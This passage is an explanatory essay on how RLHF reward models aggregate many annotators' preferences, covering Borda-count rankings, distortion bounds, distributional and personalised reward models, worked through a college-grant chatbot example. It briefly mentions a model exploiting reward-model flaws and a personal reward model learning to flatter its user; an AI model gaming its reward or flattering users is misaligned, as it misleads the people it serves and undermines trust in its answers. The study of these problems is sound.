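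Chipeniuk, Katz and Walker show in *Approximate Aggregation* that approximate aggregation breaks down when wealth is very unequal and many poor households can't borrow against future income. These households would like to spend some of that income now but can't, so they use an extra unit of wealth differently from rich ones.

Consumption is more sensitive to wealth inequality than capital is, because poor households account for a much larger share of spending than of wealth. *Macroeconomics and Household Heterogeneity* (Krueger, Mitman and Perri, 2016) finds that wealth inequality can make a recession's effects significantly worse if many households have very little wealth and sharply increase their saving when the recession begins, as they do in American survey data. Economists at the Chicago Fed argue that even models with a realistic number of poor households probably underestimate how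 far consumption fell in the Great Recession, because they leave out other important changes at the time.

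## Reward models trained on many people's preferences

Companies that train language models also rely on a representative agent. They ask many people which of two answers is better, fit one utility function to the pooled judgements, and train the model to give answers that score well on it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF constructs a "mythical" user whose utility best explains everyone's comparisons. Real people then use a model that was trained to please this mythical user.

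### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people.
2. They show annotators a question with two answers and ask which is better. In one example from a public data set called PRISM, the annotator preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president to one naming Jacob Zuma.
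3. They take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This is the reward model. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. Developers adjust the network to make the judgements they collected as probable as possible.
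4. They train the original language model to produce answers with high scores, but penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it might exploit flaws in the reward model.

The reward model receives the question and the answers but not the identity of the annotator, so it is a pooled model. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, ideal training in step 4 would give each answer a probability of

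$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s\,r(y)},$$

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose that 61% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a score difference of 0.45, and that the starting model gives both answers equally often. With s = 1, the trained model gives answer A 61% of the time. With s = 10, it gives A 99% of the time, and the 39% who prefer B almost never get it.

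Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues treat it as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so the results below apply to both. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a variant that needs no pooled preferences because it replaces the reward model with a function that verifies answers, which is possible for a maths problem but not for career advice.

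### Ranking answers by how often they win

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what the score means when judgements depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or how they understood the instructions.

A reward model trained on many annotators' choices provably ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of annotators who prefer an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes that developers pick pairs of answers uniformly at random, collect unlimited judgements, and let the reward model give any answer any score. Borda count is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

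The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to the score of answer y can make the judgements more probable. This requires y's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} P(y \text{ over } z).$$

Both sums run over all n answers and count y against itself as a tie. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

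In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, everyone always picks the answer that is better for them:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Answer a has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But b gets the highest score because it beats c 90% of the time. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people prefer b to a, but only 40% do.

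This result depends on how often c appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that covers any way of sampling answers and measures the win rate against answers sampled the same way. In the example, b ranks first only if c makes up more than a quarter of the sampled answers. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding two paraphrases of a would reduce c to a fifth of the pool and put a first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers must decide which answers count as similar.

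Annotators can also influence the ranking by lying. If just over a sixth of the people who like a best claimed to prefer c to b, b's win rate would fall below 0.60 and a would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives annotators an incentive to lie in this way.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 Pew survey questions to test how often sampling matters with real opinions. They estimated how much different groups valued each option and calculated the Borda ranking under different ways of sampling the options. Different sampling could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). These figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on an assumed model of choice and survey options differ from chatbot answers.

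Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. The best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong if that lets it match many others more closely.

### The student grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information instead of something else, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2. Whether the score reflects this depends on how consistently students choose:

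| How students choose | Share preferring the grant information | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Always what is better for them | 20% | −1.39 |
| By the logit formula, with differences of −1 and +10 | 42% | −0.34 |
| Ten times as erratically, with differences of −0.1 and +1 | 53% | +0.10 |

The score has the right sign only when students choose very erratically. The logit curve is then nearly straight over the relevant range, so a student who cares ten times as much moves the share about ten times as far. If students always choose the option that is better for them, a student who would gain 10 has no more effect on the share than one who would gain 0.1.

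Further training steps can increase the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives the grant information half the time, a score difference of −1.39 reduces this to 20% with s = 1 and to 1.5% with s = 3. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, treating disagreement as noise. This would remove the low-income students' judgements from the data.

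Goals other than average utility are possible. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average utility with a theorem that derives adding up utilities from widely accepted axioms, though it notes that the theorem concerns gambles rather than certain outcomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme utilities could also be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the case of the grant, however, the strong preferences come from students who need the money.

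### When the score gets the order right

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score ranks answers by average utility if people disagree about all of them in the same way. The deviations of individual people's utilities from each answer's average must follow the same distribution for every answer and be independent between answers, and small differences between these deviations must be possible. Of any two answers, the one with the higher average is then more likely to be chosen.

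The grant information fails this condition because people disagree about it much more than about ordinary advice. Independence is also unlikely, since someone who likes one detailed answer will probably like other detailed answers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the order given by the score may still be right without it.

More annotators would not solve the problem if each judgement is anonymous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such data, even with only two answers and two types of people. In the grant example, in the second row of the table, 42% of students prefer the grant information and average utility rises by 1.2. If the information instead lowered every student's utility by 0.34, the share would be the same, but average utility would fall. This is another failure of identification, because the data can't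 distinguish the two populations. Any method must recommend the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

Another example from Shirali and colleagues suggests that the harm can be small. One type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. With logit choices, though, they win only 50.3% of their comparisons, so they barely come out ahead. If everyone always chose the summary they preferred, medium summaries would win 67%.

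### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average utility any model could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}.$$

The analysis assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers an answer with utility u to one with utility v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u−v))). A higher β means people choose more consistently. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

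On this scale, ordinary advice is worth 0.1 to high-income students and 0 to low-income students, while the grant information is worth 0 to high-income students and 1 to low-income students. On average, ordinary advice is worth 0.08 and the grant information 0.20, so a model that always gives ordinary advice has a distortion of 2.5. The second row of the grant table corresponds to β = 10 and the third to β = 1.

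If each person makes one comparison, there are populations in which every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 |

More consistent judgements allow a larger loss, because they reveal less about how much people care.

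Nash learning achieves this lower limit. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted model, rather than giving each answer a score. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes the answers in the cycle. In the example with answers a, b and c, it picks a, because a majority prefers a to either alternative. But at β = 10, it still leaves out the grant information, because 58% of students prefer something else. Even the best guarantee therefore allows the loss to low-income students in this example.

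Gölz and colleagues show that, for large β, the distortion of RLHF without a drift penalty is at least about β and at most a multiple of β². With a limit on drift, they find that distortion can grow exponentially with β, and can be unbounded if developers sample the two answers in a pair in a correlated way.

The exponential result may make RLHF look worse than it usually is. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, who include Nika Haghtalab from the earlier paper, call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle of their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data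 and its probability under the starting model. B is 2.3 if the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of ten in either direction, and 6.9 if they differ by at most a factor of a thousand.

If there is no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, so RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The analysis assumes that developers cap extreme scores. They can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. Data sets such as PRISM, which contain answers from several models, may create a larger mismatch.

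The main limitation is therefore the data, since no method can do much better in the worst case with one anonymous comparison per person. Even so, some judgements may have too much or too little influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that giving more weight to some sources of training data can raise total welfare, while giving more to others lowers it. RLHF only makes these effects on welfare cancel out on average, whereas maximum welfare requires each effect to be zero.

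### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models predict a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

This is a version of Thurstone's model of comparative judgement, with a separate variance for each answer. The researchers summarise disagreement with r², the fraction of variation in utility due to differences between answers rather than hidden context.

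They tested the method on comparisons from Anthropic, in which annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for one trained on both. A second version of the method gave lower values but the same pattern.

The model detected a conflict between two sets of instructions, not between people. The researchers also sharpened this conflict by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, because the question in the original data usually revealed which instructions applied. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method detects ordinary disagreement between annotators.

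They then used the distributions to avoid harmful answers. In tests with prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when it compared average utilities, but 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of that answer's distribution. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

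Such caution would not help low-income students. The grant information has a high average utility, but most students mildly dislike it, so its lowest utilities are below those of ordinary advice. A cautious model would reject it for the same reason it rejects a harmful answer.

The predicted variances also depend on the formula's assumptions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with anonymous data, most practical methods can't reliably estimate how much the difference in utility between two options varies from person to person. A high variance may mean that annotators disagree with each other or that each one chooses inconsistently.

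### Linking judgements by the same person

A second judgement from each person helps tell these two populations apart, as it did for the uniform and divided populations at the start. If students judge the grant information twice and decide afresh each time, 26% of the population with mixed incomes will prefer it both times, compared with 17% of the population in which everyone slightly dislikes it. Developers can avoid asking the same question twice by linking each person's judgements on different questions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal all the types of people in a population and how common each type is. How long a person takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

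Shirali and colleagues use paired judgements to estimate the variance of people's utility differences and partly correct the training objective. If developers can collect a judgement from every type of person on each pair of answers, there is also an exact method, which uses only the unanimous verdicts. With logit choices, each person's odds of preferring A to B are e raised to their utility difference. For a panel, the odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than for B are therefore

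$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } A)}{P(\text{all prefer } B)} = \prod_i e^{d_i} = e^{\sum_i d_i},$$

where d_i is member i's utility difference. These odds depend only on the total difference, so they always favour the answer with the higher average utility.

A panel of four high-income students and one low-income student has a total difference of −4 + 10 = 6 in favour of the grant information. When the panel is unanimous, it favours the information by about 400 to 1, although most individual judgements go against it. But only about one such panel in 190 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best model must ignore every panel whose members disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but needs more computation and storage.

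In a test with three simulated types of user who preferred answers of different lengths, an ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of pairs in the same order as average utility. Training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 93.9%. Ignoring differences between users therefore did limited harm, at least when users disagreed only about length.

Averaging the scores of different types still requires an assumption about how consistently each type chooses. As with the electricity customers, types that choose more consistently will seem to care more, so they will have more influence on the average.

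### Protecting the worst-off

A developer could instead choose the answer that is best for whoever ends up worst off. This requires comparing people's levels of utility, but a person's choices reveal only differences in utility between answers. Adding 5 to the utility a person gets from every answer would not change any of their choices.

In the grant example, if both groups get a utility of 0 from ordinary advice, the grant information lowers high-income students to −1, so the rule rejects it. But if low-income students are worse off to begin with and have a utility of −5 with ordinary advice, the grant information raises them to +5. The lowest utility is then −1 with the information and −5 without it, so the rule accepts it. Shirali and colleagues rule out this approach because the best answer can depend on information that choices don't contain. Developers who want to protect the worst-off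 must use other information, such as income, to identify them.

### Different answers for different groups

If the chatbot knows which students have low incomes, it can show the grant information only to them. Average utility then rises by 2 instead of 1.2, and nobody loses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops this idea. Its method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. A user can belong to several groups.

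The researchers tested it with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They hid the ratings from each method and gave it one simulated comparison per person. The method then chose probabilities for serving each coffee, which had to stay fairly close to equal, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The six groups were everyone and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

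| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned answers | 1.08 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Every coffee equally often, without training | 1.12 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix of coffees for the group would have given its members 28% more utility. Both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare in the whole population, but they served the worst-off group less well than choosing coffees at random did. The experiment did not include RLHF.

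The developer has to choose the groups in advance, and the method can't help people whose tastes differ from their group's. The method also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total to be as accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 10%.

### Personal reward models

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) goes further and suggests ways to fit a model to each user. Developers could give each user a list of numbers describing their tastes, as the chess researchers did for players, or train a small set of extra parameters for each user. They could also put the user's past conversations and stated preferences into the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on one benchmark and argues that it helps people with unusual preferences without making answers worse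 for anyone else.

That argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as whether an explanation should be short or technical. But most users will rate few answers, and a separate reward model for each of them would probably fit chance patterns, as the personal chess models did with 1,000 games. Partial pooling would help, but its estimates would be least accurate for people with unusual tastes, who would gain most from personalisation.

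Students also lose some privacy, because to show the grant information to the right ones, a company must ask about their families' incomes or infer them from what the students write. The company could use the same information to sell them loans.

Flattery may be harder to avoid with a personal reward model, which will learn to favour agreement if its user gives high ratings to answers that agree with them. A pooled model can learn to flatter too, but its annotators want different answers to disputed questions, which limits how far it can side with any one of them. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, manipulation and the entrenchment of users' existing values among the risks of personalisation, and proposes keeping the same safety rules for everyone. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

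Gârbacea also suggests that models ask users clarifying questions, which can sometimes personalise answers without a profile. The college chatbot could ask whether a student wants information about financial aid. This would take high-income students a few seconds, and the company would not need to store anyone's income.
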